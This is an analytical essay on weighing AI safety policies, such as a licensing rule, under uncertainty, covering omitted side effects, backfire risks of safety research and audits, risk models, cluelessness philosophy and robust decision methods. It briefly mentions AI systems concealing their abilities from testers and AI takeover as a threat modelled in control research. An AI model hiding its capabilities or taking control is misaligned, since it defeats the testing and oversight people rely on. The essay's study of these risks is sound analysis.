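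No evidence about AI policy is precise enough to rule out an omitted harm of a quarter of a percentage point from the licensing rule. The recommendation in the AI Futures Project's worked example is much more secure. Its regulation lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so omitted harms would have to add 35 points to cancel the benefit, nearly doubling the remaining risk. Anyone who rejects that recommendation because of side effects should be able to name one that large.

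### Pathways that are easy to leave out

The short post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* collects mechanisms by which safety work could do harm. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who puts the odds that such work does good at "worse than 51/49". The post's own estimate, held very loosely, is a 60 percent chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far. The post mostly names mechanisms without measuring them, and the evidence elsewhere is thin too.

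Safety research can speed up the development of more capable AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which later helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* notes similar worries about tests of dangerous capabilities and about interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, another short post, proposes that funders score research programmes for uncertainty about their sign, as well as scale, neglectedness and chance of success.

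The main counterargument is that companies wanted useful products anyway and would have found the same techniques a little later. If so, safety researchers are responsible only for the months by which they sped up progress. In Gan's model of a single company, a project at the start of the takeoff period that brings all later capabilities forward by one month breaks even if it also produces about a month's worth of the company's usual safety learning. Few projects would produce that much safety learning, but few would speed up all capabilities by a month either.

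Audits can do harm through false assurance. Suppose that 20 percent of new systems are dangerous and a developer's other precautions prevent half of the resulting catastrophes, leaving a risk of 10 percent. An audit catches 30 percent of the dangerous systems. If the developer relaxes after a pass, so that its other precautions prevent only 20 percent of catastrophes, the risk rises to 20 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 11.2 percent. The audit raises the risk if those precautions prevent less than about 29 percent of catastrophes. An audit that catches at least half of the dangerous systems can't raise the risk in this example, even if the developer drops every other precaution.

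There are good reasons to doubt that current tests catch so much. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who probe AI systems for dangers can test only for those they have imagined, and that a system may conceal its abilities. It discusses an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference, but that doesn't show whether the same teams would have found a deadlier plan later. It is harder to say how far developers relax after a reassuring result, though investors before the 2008 financial crisis certainly relied too much on top credit ratings for mortgage securities. An AI auditor can reduce the problem by stating plainly what it didn't test.

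Researchers can also do harm by fixing visible problems, because the fixes can bring deployment forward. An AI system that insults customers is hard to sell, so its developer has a reason to delay deployment, which gives researchers time to study less obvious dangers. Suppose a fix removes 2 points of visible risk, and research reduces hidden risk by 5 percent a month, to 8 points by the original deployment date. The fix then does more harm than good if it brings deployment forward by more than about four months. However, companies have released chatbots that everyone knew would invent facts, so visible faults may delay deployment too little for this effect to matter much.

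Warnings can attract new developers as well as provoke existing rivals, because saying that AI could overpower humanity implies that it will be very powerful. According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, AI safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the best historical evidence for any pathway on the list, but it doesn't establish whether the net effect was good or bad, because other founders might have started similar companies with less interest in safety. The effect is probably also weaker now that AI's commercial success attracts developers more than any warning does.

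Political backlash could prevent a government from passing a better law later. The licensing rule's average benefit of 0.25 points would disappear if backlash made a future law worth 5 points 5 percentage points less likely. Activists can also polarise voters over AI, so that one party opposes any safety rule. Backlash can undo a policy, as when France cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax in 2018 after mass protests. It is harder to show that backlash leaves a country worse off than if nobody had tried the policy. An early rule may also make later ones easier, because it creates an agency with trained staff.

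Many models leave out concentration of power as an outcome, as well as the pathway to it. If the payoff node counts only extinction and loss of control over AI as harms, a future in which a group of people used AI to seize permanent power would count as a success. Licensing may make such a seizure more likely by leaving advanced AI to a few large companies or a government, but spreading AI widely could let more people misuse it.

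Someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction should reject the licensing rule if it raises the chance of tyranny by more than 0.25 percentage points. It would take a much larger increase to defeat the case for having fewer labs. In Gan's main racing model, the risk is 81 percent with four labs and 53 percent with two, so going from four labs to two would have to raise the chance of tyranny by 28 points to cancel the benefit, though the benefit is no more certain than the model.

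### Omissions that help, or only widen the range

A model can also leave out ways that a policy helps. A licensing agency would learn which companies were training which systems, and might react faster in an emergency. Its inspectors could make an international agreement easier to verify. M is the sum of all omitted effects, both harmful and beneficial, so an analyst who adds three overlooked harms and no overlooked benefits may make the estimate less accurate.

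The omitted effects may be harmful on balance, because people propose a policy when they see how it could help, and they usually model those benefits first. But the direction of the bias depends on who builds the model. A company that opposes licensing, for example, is likely to include the harm from developers relocating and leave out the benefits of inspections.

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, describes two consequences of omission in the overview of its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. If a model leaves out considerations that would lower the value of some outcomes, its results are too optimistic. If the analyst is merely unsure which parameters belong in the model, the results cover too narrow a range. Leaving out M shifts the estimate by the average of M. If that average is zero, including M would only widen the range.

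Suppose an omitted effect is equally likely to add or subtract one point, independently of q. The licensing rule's average effect stays at −0.25, but its range grows from between −2 and +1.5 points to between −3 and +2.5. The government should still adopt the rule if it has to choose now. If it could first learn the direction of the omitted effect, it would adopt the rule only in the favourable case, where the average is −1.25. Its expected reduction in risk would rise from 0.25 to 0.625 points. Learning the effect's direction is therefore worth 0.375 points, slightly more than learning q, even though omitting the effect didn't bias the estimate.

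### What happened when Bates added time to a risk model

Most work on uncertainty in AI risk has concerned the numbers that go into a model. Carlsmith's argument, for example, treats catastrophe as the result of six steps, each with its own probability, that must all happen. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and examined how their uncertainty about each step affected the overall estimate. Bates's preferred estimate of the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6 percent, far below the product of the average answers.

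That drop comes largely from summarising the results differently. One low probability in the chain makes the whole product low, so a typical combination of answers gives a low risk. But if the answers to different questions are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages. A government that wants to minimise the expected chance of catastrophe needs this higher figure. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* cautions that its results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions.

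Bates then tested one of those assumptions. The coin-toss model covers whether an AI catastrophe would happen, but not whether something else would happen first. Bates turned it into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to alignment good enough to remove the danger. Bates kept the probability of each step at its survey average and ran thousands of simulations in which the time each step takes varied, also based on the survey's answers. The result of each simulation was whichever outcome came first.

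The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that used only those medians would always have the solution arrive a few years too late. The simulations also included the view of the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected the solution to arrive first. Part of the fall is less reassuring because it comes from simulations in which an unrelated disaster happened before AI could cause one.

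Bates doesn't present the second model as better for every purpose. It assumes that researchers solve alignment in one step and that they mainly need time, when they may need money or expertise instead. The simpler model makes neither assumption.

A lower level of risk is also not yet a reason to change a policy. Cutting every risk in the licensing example by a third, for instance, would shrink the rule's benefit but leave the advice the same. Even a complete reversal of the structure may leave a policy's effect alone. Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe could be the default, which people avoid only if several things go right. Take six steps with a probability of 0.7 each:

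| | Catastrophe needs six failures | Safety needs six successes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| Effect of improving one step by 0.1 | −1.7 points | −1.7 points |

The two structures disagree enormously about the danger but agree exactly about the value of this policy.

Adding time to a model does matter for policies that change when things happen, such as a pause. A coin-toss model contains no dates, so a pause has no effect in it unless the analyst changes one of the probabilities by hand. In Bates's version, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, which implies a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay. Bates wasn't confident that the model could support this conclusion, which also depends on alignment research continuing during the delay.

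### Searching for unlisted scenarios

A structural test is possible only after someone has noticed the assumption to be tested. Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation for finding more of these assumptions. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. They aim to move events from the third group to the second before they happen.

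It resembles an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and insurers must estimate their losses from the blast, contamination and business interruption. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Nothing like it has happened, so insurers could not estimate the losses from past claims alone.

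For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group with experience in insurance would estimate the probability of the catastrophe over a given period and the damage it would cause. The group would also track real events. The agency would combine these estimates into a new estimate of the overall risk, publish it with the scenario, and then repeat the process with another scenario.

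Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the estimators to be independent. This seems wise, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. They also want each story to identify actions the outcome depends on, including a different action that would have prevented it. This makes the method useful for finding omitted pathways. For example, if a catastrophe depends on a developer trusting an audit, the estimators can judge how likely that is with and without the licensing rule. The difference is the pathway's contribution to M.

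The analyst can then compare the total with the switching value. Suppose the first round of scenarios adds 0.1 points of harm, the second 0.05 and the third 0.025. If later rounds keep halving, the total will approach 0.2 points, which is too little to outweigh the licensing rule's benefit of 0.25. But one large unexpected harm in the tenth round would change that, and a steady decline might only mean that the writers were running out of ideas.

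The process introduces its own bias if it collects only disasters, so for a policy decision the writers should also describe catastrophes that the rule prevents in ways the model omits. If the stories overlap, adding their probabilities counts some futures twice. Insurers can check their prices for house fires against thousands of claims, but their numbers for an AI catastrophe would still be judgments. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method can't remove deep ambiguity, but they expect it to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague danger may look less likely once someone has to spell out each step.

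### Adding a general chance of backfire

A much quicker approach is to give every project some chance of backfiring without saying how, as Rethink Priorities does in its cross-cause model. Each simulation draws random values for the parameters, then randomly determines whether the project succeeds, does nothing or makes matters worse. In some simulations, an attempt to prevent extinction causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

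A comment on *Assessment of AI safety agendas* lists the model's default values for a very large project to prevent AI catastrophe. The project has a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that it lowers the risk of extinction and a 30 percent chance that it raises it. The model's overview explains the mechanism but doesn't give these figures. They are consistent with a discussion of the model's launch, where a user put the project's chance of success at 3 percent, apparently by rounding the 2.7 percent chance of any effect. But that 2.7 percent includes harmful effects. Under these defaults, the chance of a good effect is 0.7 × 2.7 percent, or about 1.9 percent, and the chance of a bad one is about 0.8 percent.

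The bad effect is 30 percent as large as the good one. If success would lower the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 percent, backfire would raise it to 10.6 percent. It would be easy to misread the 30 percent as a proportion of the total risk, which would put the risk after backfire at 13 percent. Given that the project has some effect, its average is

0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −1.22 points,

compared with −0.5 under the misreading. The 97.3 percent shrinks this average but can't change its sign. With the 70/30 split, the project does harm on average only if the bad effect is more than 2.3 times as large as the good one. With the default size, it does harm only if the chance of a good effect, given some effect, is below 23 percent.

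These defaults therefore build in a favourable answer, and they are guesses. The model's developers couldn't agree on authoritative values, and one of them told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults for such projects.

In the same discussion, Rethink Priorities conceded that a project costing billions might be more likely to have some effect but less likely to have a good one.

A general backfire branch is also a poor substitute for a specific pathway. Suppose an analyst overlooked relocation but gave the licensing rule the same 70/30 split. The estimated net effect would be −1.22 points whatever the value of q, so the analyst would recommend the rule even at q = 0.4, where it raises the risk by 0.8 points. If every policy gets the same branch, all their benefits shrink in the same proportion, so the branch doesn't help a government choose between them.

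### When risk aversion turns the result negative

The small chance of backfire matters much more to someone who is averse to causing harm. One way to represent this is to rank a project's possible effects from worst to best and give extra weight to the worst. Count a success as +1 and a backfire as −0.3. The calculation starts from the worst effect and adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight w(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well:

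value = −0.3 + 0.3 × w(0.9919) + 1 × w(0.0189).

If w(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value, about +0.0165. A risk-averse person gives small chances of success less weight than their probability. Suppose someone would give up saving 10 people for certain to try to save 1,000 only if the chance of success were at least 5 percent. At 1 percent, the two options save the same number on average. If w(p) is a power of p, it is about p^1.54 for this person, and the project's value is −0.0015. The value is negative for anyone who would require a chance of about 4 percent or more. Without the backfire branch, it would be positive at any level of this kind of risk aversion.

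Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies several such weightings to two invented projects meant to reduce existential risk. One has a higher expected value but a greater chance of backfiring. The scores below are powers of ten, for projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and −5 means at least that much harm.

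| Weighting | Riskier project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 5 | 4 |
| Extra weight on the project's worst-ranked effects | −5 | −3 |
| Extra weight on its harms in proportion to their size | −5 | −2 |
| Mild aversion to uncertain probabilities | 3 | 4 |
| Stronger aversion to uncertain probabilities | −5 | 4 |
| Extra weight on the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 |
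| The same, with strong aversion to uncertain probabilities | −4 | 3 |

The riskier project is harmful under four of the six risk-averse weightings, and the safer one is harmful under two. The levels of aversion are rough, because Rethink Priorities based them on intuition and a Twitter poll.

The second and third rows are hard for a government to defend because they penalise a catastrophe that the project causes more heavily than an equal catastrophe that it fails to prevent. The people who die are just as badly off either way. Putting extra weight on the worst states of the world avoids this problem, and it can't reverse the advice on the licensing rule. That example has only two outcomes, so anyone who wants to avoid the worse one should prefer whichever option makes it less likely.

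Aversion to uncertain probabilities is easier to justify, and it can reverse the advice. If the government weights the upper half of the range for q twice as heavily as the lower half, the weighted average of q rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and the rule's net effect becomes +0.04 points.

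## Does expected value still give advice when the sign is unknown?

Suppose the government's advisers agree that the probability of relocation, q, is between 0.1 and 0.5, but can't say which values in that range are more likely. The licensing rule's net effect could be anything from −1.3 to +1.5 points. Averaging over the range doesn't settle whether the rule raises or lowers the risk, because the result depends on how the advisers weight the values of q. If they treat every value as equally likely, the average q is 0.30 and the rule raises the risk by 0.1 points. If they spread their uncertainty evenly over the log-odds of q, which is just as natural a scale for a probability, the average q is 0.27 and the rule lowers the risk by 0.13 points.

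Philosophers call a person clueless if that person has no adequate grounds for saying which of two acts has the better consequences overall. They disagree about whether expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, can still guide such a person.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about the consequences of nearly everything we do, so an ethical theory that judges acts by their consequences can't guide us. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) illustrates the worry with a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who was said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Ordinary acts have large consequences too. Helping a stranger across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive, and so everything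 those children and their descendants do.

Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* why these effects almost certainly don't all cancel out. If n independent effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects of one unit each, the total is typically about 80 units in either direction. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 percent confident that an act will turn out better than the alternative.

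Greaves argues that this needn't trouble anyone who goes by expected value. For every story in which helping the stranger leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally probable one in which walking past does, so the two add nothing to the difference in expected value between the acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. A licensing law will also change who is born, and one of those people might build a catastrophic AI, but the same is true of rejecting the law, so an analyst can safely leave such effects out.

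Lenman rejects this reasoning because it depends on a principle of indifference: if you have no more reason to believe one possibility than another, give them equal probabilities. The principle can contradict itself. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes the probability of red a half, or into ten colours, which makes it a tenth. (The two averages for q differ for the same reason.)

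Greaves replies that the paradox rules out only the unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers rely on some version of it when they start from a neutral assumption about whether a drug works, and the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that equal probabilities are plainly right. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple cases and harder ones fails. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues against Lenman that the distant consequences of our acts would still matter even if we couldn't track them.

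### Reasons on both sides

Symmetry does not resolve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. This arises when we have some reasons to think that one act's wider effects will be systematically better than another's, other reasons to think they will be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they may also enlarge the population, or shrink it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. A larger population could strain natural resources or produce more inventions. Foreign health funding could also reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. None of these considerations has an equal and opposite one to cancel it.

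The licensing rule has the same structure, because evidence about how thoroughly licensed companies test their systems barely helps an official estimate how many companies would leave. Greaves notes that governments face choices like this all the time, such as whether to go to war or raise taxes to pay for healthcare.

### Picking a number anyway

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, see no special difficulty here. In their view, a rational person has a definite probability for everything, even if it is only a best guess. Any value of q other than 2/7 then determines whether the government should adopt the rule. At 0.28 it should, because the rule lowers the risk by 0.04 points, and at 0.29 it should not. Even such a small reduction can be worthwhile, since it would save more than three million lives on average if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive.

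Gregory Lewis, who defends this approach, interprets complex cluelessness as credal fragility. A probability is fragile if more evidence or thought would probably change it a lot, and resilient if it would stay about the same. Suppose two officials both estimate q at 0.25. One has studied the question so thoroughly that nothing will change the estimate. The other thinks q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. They should make the same choice if they have to choose now, but only the second would gain from learning q before choosing.

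Lewis defends using precise numbers mainly on the practical ground that people who do so make better decisions. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness* that this argument is circular. To say which method gives better decisions on average, someone must first decide how much weight each kind of decision deserves, and that already requires a precise probability distribution.

The circularity matters less where people get quick feedback. Election forecasters can learn from the results whether their precise guesses were any good. Nobody can check a guess about the probability of an AI catastrophe this way. A guess about q is somewhat easier to check, since an official could at least look at how companies responded to earlier regulations.

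### When the probabilities disagree

The advisers can describe their imprecise beliefs with a representor instead of a single probability. A representor is the set of all probability functions consistent with the evidence. Theirs has one function for each value of q from 0.1 to 0.5.

Expected value then needs a further rule for choosing, because the functions can give different answers. Under the maximality rule, a person prefers one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every function in the set. They may choose any option to which no alternative is preferred. Licensing lowers the risk at q = 0.1 and raises it at q = 0.5, so the government has no preference and may adopt licensing or not.

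This differs from a tie, where any small bonus would decide between the two options. Suppose the government adds safety training for licensed companies, which lowers the risk by a further 0.2 points whatever q is. The new rule is better than the original, but its net effect still runs from −1.5 to +1.3 points, so the government still has no preference between licensing and no licensing.

Greaves doubts that maximality explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, since it permits both options just as it would in a tie. Greaves suggests a more promising explanation, that there is no fact of the matter about whether each option is permissible. On this account, a conscientious official has to act without being able to find out whether the act is right.

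Imprecise beliefs don't always lead to cluelessness. If q is known to be 0.1 and only the general level of danger is uncertain, the rule cuts the risk by 13 percent under every function, so the rule is preferable under maximality.

Mogensen defends maximality because it doesn't require a preference where the evidence supports none, but admits that it has faults. The philosopher Adam Elga's example of two bets shows one of them. The first bet pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second bet swaps these outcomes. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet if the probability of the claim is imprecise enough, maximality permits someone to turn down the first bet and then the second.

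A government could make a similar mistake by assessing measures one at a time. Suppose it can combine licensing with a treaty that sends safety inspectors abroad. Having fewer inspectors at home adds 1.5 points to the risk, but the inspectors abroad reduce it by 7 points if development moves there. With both measures, the risk is 9.5 percent whether development moves or not, which is half a point lower than with neither.

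Maximality now rules out doing nothing, which it permitted when licensing alone was the only alternative. It still permits licensing alone, which is better than the package if q is below about 0.21. Mogensen notes that adding a third option can rule out one that was previously permitted. An official who can't tell whether a policy helps may therefore do better to look for a second measure that covers the cases where the first does harm than to keep arguing about q.

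Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) criticises the sharp boundary of the set. If the largest reasonable value of q is 0.28, licensing is better under every function and the government should adopt it, but if that value is 0.29, the government has no preference. Nobody can draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities that finely, so Vinding favours rules whose verdicts change more gradually. The precise Bayesian's advice also reverses abruptly, at q = 2/7, but the two options are almost equally good there, so a small error in q loses very little expected value.

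### From charities to AI

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice that seems easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish, while a charity that distributes bed nets can save a child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, generally prefer the bed nets.

But if future generations count as much as people alive now, the comparison depends mostly on long-term effects. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that lowering the chance of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bed nets could very slightly raise or lower that chance by affecting population growth or the pace of invention. If even one probability function in a donor's representor makes the expected harm large enough, maximality doesn't favour the bed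 nets.

Mogensen doubts that work on AI risk solves the problem by aiming directly at the long term. Nobody can observe whether such work achieves its ultimate aim, and people's intuitions about what works have a poor record in areas where researchers can test them. Mogensen can't prove that a reasonable representor has to be so wide, and is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual conclusions are true. The difficulty is finding a decision theory that supports those conclusions without understating the uncertainty.

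Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill think that reasonable uncertainty about AI is narrower than this. They don't believe that any reasonable representor contains a function on which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives on average. If they are right, no reasonable representor contains a function on which the spending does harm on average either. That is hard to accept for AI safety work in general, which could backfire in many ways, but easier to accept for measures with few ways to cause harm. In Gan's model of a single company, for example, moving computing power from customers to safety research can't raise the risk.

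### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni argues that the problem is more fundamental, because of "unawareness". We think about the future in coarse categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", that each cover countless futures of very different value. We also haven't thought of some possibilities at all.

DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. The first is that to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. The second is that we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The third is that it is too coarse whichever two acts we compare. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. The conclusion covers only reasons that weigh the consequences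 for everyone, everywhere and for all time, so someone could still have other good reasons to be honest or compassionate.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. In one set of guesses, the research makes a lasting AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely and a future under benevolent humans 1 percentage point more likely, and a future under AI has a value of 0.7. The research then does good overall only if a future under benevolent humans has a value above about 1.4 (the switching value), so it does good at a value of 2 and harm at 0.2. To judge whether the true value is above 1.4, we would have to know, for instance, whether humans or AIs would think more carefully before permanently fixing their values.

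MacAskill and others reply that because we don't know which way the unknown effects point, we should expect them to cancel out. An analyst who followed this advice would assume that the effects a model omits are zero on average. DiGiovanni answers that the analyst can't keep this assumption after discovering a new effect, because each discovery is evidence about what else might be missing. Robi Rahman, a commenter, saw this as good news, because if discoveries show how our estimates are biased, we can correct them. But DiGiovanni says the evidence supports conflicting conclusions. An analyst who has just found three overlooked harms of licensing might infer that there are many more, that few are left, or that colleagues are more inclined to look for harms than for benefits.

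A broader objection is that we are also unaware of many things in everyday life, yet still make sensible choices. DiGiovanni's test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Everyday choices usually pass because we understand them fairly well and have made similar ones before. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear how good our understanding must be to support a best guess. This seems right, and it matters for AI policy because we understand much of it less well than everyday choices but better than the fate of the cosmos.

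A competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay about third and mixed actions, and Vinding shared second. According to *Results*, the judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but did not significantly change their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton. All three had helped develop the case for cluelessness, so their reaction is only weak evidence that the case withstands criticism.

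### Do past reversals justify pessimism?

DiGiovanni argues partly from history that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, so they should expect to discover more. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?* (2026), Ben West challenged DiGiovanni to name a clear case in which people were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration and became confident that it was bad. West argued that the rescue of the young Hitler doesn't qualify because it is a case of simple cluelessness. He also ruled out early warnings about AI, because most of the people who gave them probably already thought the warnings might do harm.

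DiGiovanni's best candidate was campaigns to persuade people to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals probably thought these campaigns were clearly good until they realised that diners might switch to chicken, which causes far more animals to suffer for the same amount of meat. DiGiovanni also argued that West had set the bar too high. If people move from a very uncertain belief that a project helps to a very uncertain belief that it harms, that is still some evidence that their first judgement wasn't robust.

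West replied that advocates had known about the beef problem for years, pointing to a 2007 post about it. Similarly, in 2011 Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard, and by 2015 someone had told West that an AI safety institute was doing net harm for that reason. West thought people knew about these effects but misjudged their size. West added that effective altruists once talked a lot about finding new considerations, but now mostly refine old ones. DiGiovanni answered that vague awareness of a danger isn't enough if people underweight it until they see exactly how it would happen.

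Which of them is right matters to someone choosing a policy, because testing wider ranges protects against effects people have misjudged but not against effects they haven't thought of. West's reading fits the animal and AI examples better, because people had thought of the harmful pathway and could have put it in a model.

Older history gives DiGiovanni more support. Another participant in the discussion mentioned Chinese alchemists, who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that medieval altruists hoping to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without realising how much science would matter. One reply was that historical research generally finds weaker long-term effects than such stories suggest. Both examples also span centuries, so they are weak evidence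 of how often a policy's effects over the next twenty years will reverse.

### How close to even are the odds?

Holden Karnofsky's remark that the odds of doing good in AI safety are worse than 51/49 was part of a longer answer, which *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), co-written by Luc Brinkman, quotes more fully. Karnofsky thinks 60/40 is more reasonable for people who aim at a smaller effect, and that the odds for ambitious work approach 50 percent as one learns of more considerations. He still calls AI safety a great cause to work in.

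For a precise Bayesian, these views are consistent. If a project would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point when it succeeds and raise it by one when it backfires, 51/49 odds in favor of success give an average reduction of 0.02 percentage points, or about 1.6 million lives. But the project does harm on average if the bad effect is more than about 4 percent larger than the good one. Anyone who represents their beliefs with a set of probability functions would also struggle to explain why the set should include 51/49 but not 49/51.

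A rough calculation shows how little knowledge such odds imply. Suppose that a large number of independent considerations bear on a policy, all about equally important and each as likely to count for it as against it. An analyst knows a fraction f of them and adds them up. The probability that the full total has the same sign as the analyst's is

1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π.

The probability of getting the sign right is 75 percent for an analyst who knows half of the considerations, 60 percent for one who knows a tenth, and 51 percent for one who knows a thousandth.

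The probability stays above one half however small f is. This supports a common reply to cluelessness, that trying to prevent a catastrophe must be at least slightly better than not trying. Lewis argues similarly that since people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions beat chance in forecasting, their guesses about which acts do more good should too.

But the calculation assumes that the known considerations are representative of the unknown ones. DiGiovanni objects that we may notice considerations for reasons unrelated to their truth, and that we can't tell how to weigh this against our modest success at forecasting. For example, an agency that overlooks relocation will recommend the licensing rule however high q is. Estimating expected value is therefore better than not estimating it only if the people doing it also look for ways they could be wrong.

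### Setting some effects aside

Clifton and co-authors propose another way to choose, called bracketing. The decision-maker sets aside the effects about which they are clueless and decides based on the rest. For example, a donor could set aside the effects of bed nets on population growth and the distant future, and choose them because they clearly help the children who sleep under them. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts bracketing should arguably prioritize such near-term causes.

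DiGiovanni's main objection is that the way we group effects before deciding which to set aside seems arbitrary. With the licensing rule, the grouping determines the advice. Suppose the government sorts effects by pathway. It knows that licensed developers will be more careful and is clueless about relocation, so it sets relocation aside and adopts the rule.

Now suppose the government sorts effects by the person they happen to. Everyone's chance of surviving depends on both pathways, so the government is clueless about the rule's effects on each person's survival and sets them aside. Only the rule's ordinary costs remain, such as fees and paperwork, so the government rejects the rule. Sorting by person is natural for a charity whose benefits go to particular children, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because both pathways affect every person.

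### What changes for a government?

Most of these arguments concern someone who gives equal weight to all beings at all times. Governments usually have narrower aims, which removes some of the difficulty. In DiGiovanni's example, a government that simply wants to prevent an AI takeover doesn't need to compare the value of a future under AI with that of a future under humans. The research makes a takeover 2 points less likely whichever is better. (DiGiovanni also considers guesses on which the research makes a takeover more likely, and narrower aims don't help with those.)

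A shorter horizon can also help. A participant in the discussion of past reversals suggested that over the next 10 to 50 years, the risk from things we are totally unaware of may sometimes be small enough to ignore. For licensing, looking only at the near future doesn't narrow the range for q, because development could move within a few years. But it does let officials investigate the question by asking which companies could move their staff and data centres and which countries would take them. They only need to learn enough to put the whole range on one side of the switching value.

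If the evidence leaves open whether licensing makes a catastrophe more or less likely, the government still has to decide whether to license. Greaves observes that most people live with some arbitrariness in decisions of this kind and would regard constant paralysis as a disorder. The government could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as cost, public support or its treaty obligations. It should then state those reasons and not claim that licensing makes a catastrophe less likely.

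A short horizon can also produce confident advice that is wrong. In Gan's model, an initial 12-month pause that also freezes computing power slightly raises the total risk if safety research achieves nothing. But an official who counts only catastrophes in the first 18 months would see the risk fall from 75 to about 7 percent, because the pause moves most of the danger past the cut-off. Avoiding this mistake requires a horizon that covers the whole delayed path, which here is 30 months.

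## Can a policy be chosen without agreed probabilities?

A government whose advisers can't agree how to weight the values of q is in a similar position to a water company that must decide now what to build for the climate of 2080. Engineers and policy analysts call this deep uncertainty, which means that the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are or how much each outcome matters. Instead of trying to settle the probabilities first, many analysts now look for a robust policy, meaning one that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures.

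Their best-known method is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes it as a way of using computers to improve decisions rather than predictions.

### How Robust Decision Making works

An RDM study starts by listing the policies, the uncertain quantities, the relations that connect both to an outcome, and the measures for judging that outcome. For the licensing rule, the policies are to adopt it or not. The uncertain quantities are q, the probability that development moves, and r, the risk if it does. The relation is the formula for risk under the rule, 8(1 − q) + rq, and the measure is the probability of catastrophe.

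The analyst then runs every policy in many futures, each with a different combination of values. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technologies as well as tax carbon. They simulated a population of energy users and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Data and theory narrowed some inputs to a single figure but others only to a range, which left far too many combinations to run. A search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest, and Robalino and Lempert varied the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy.

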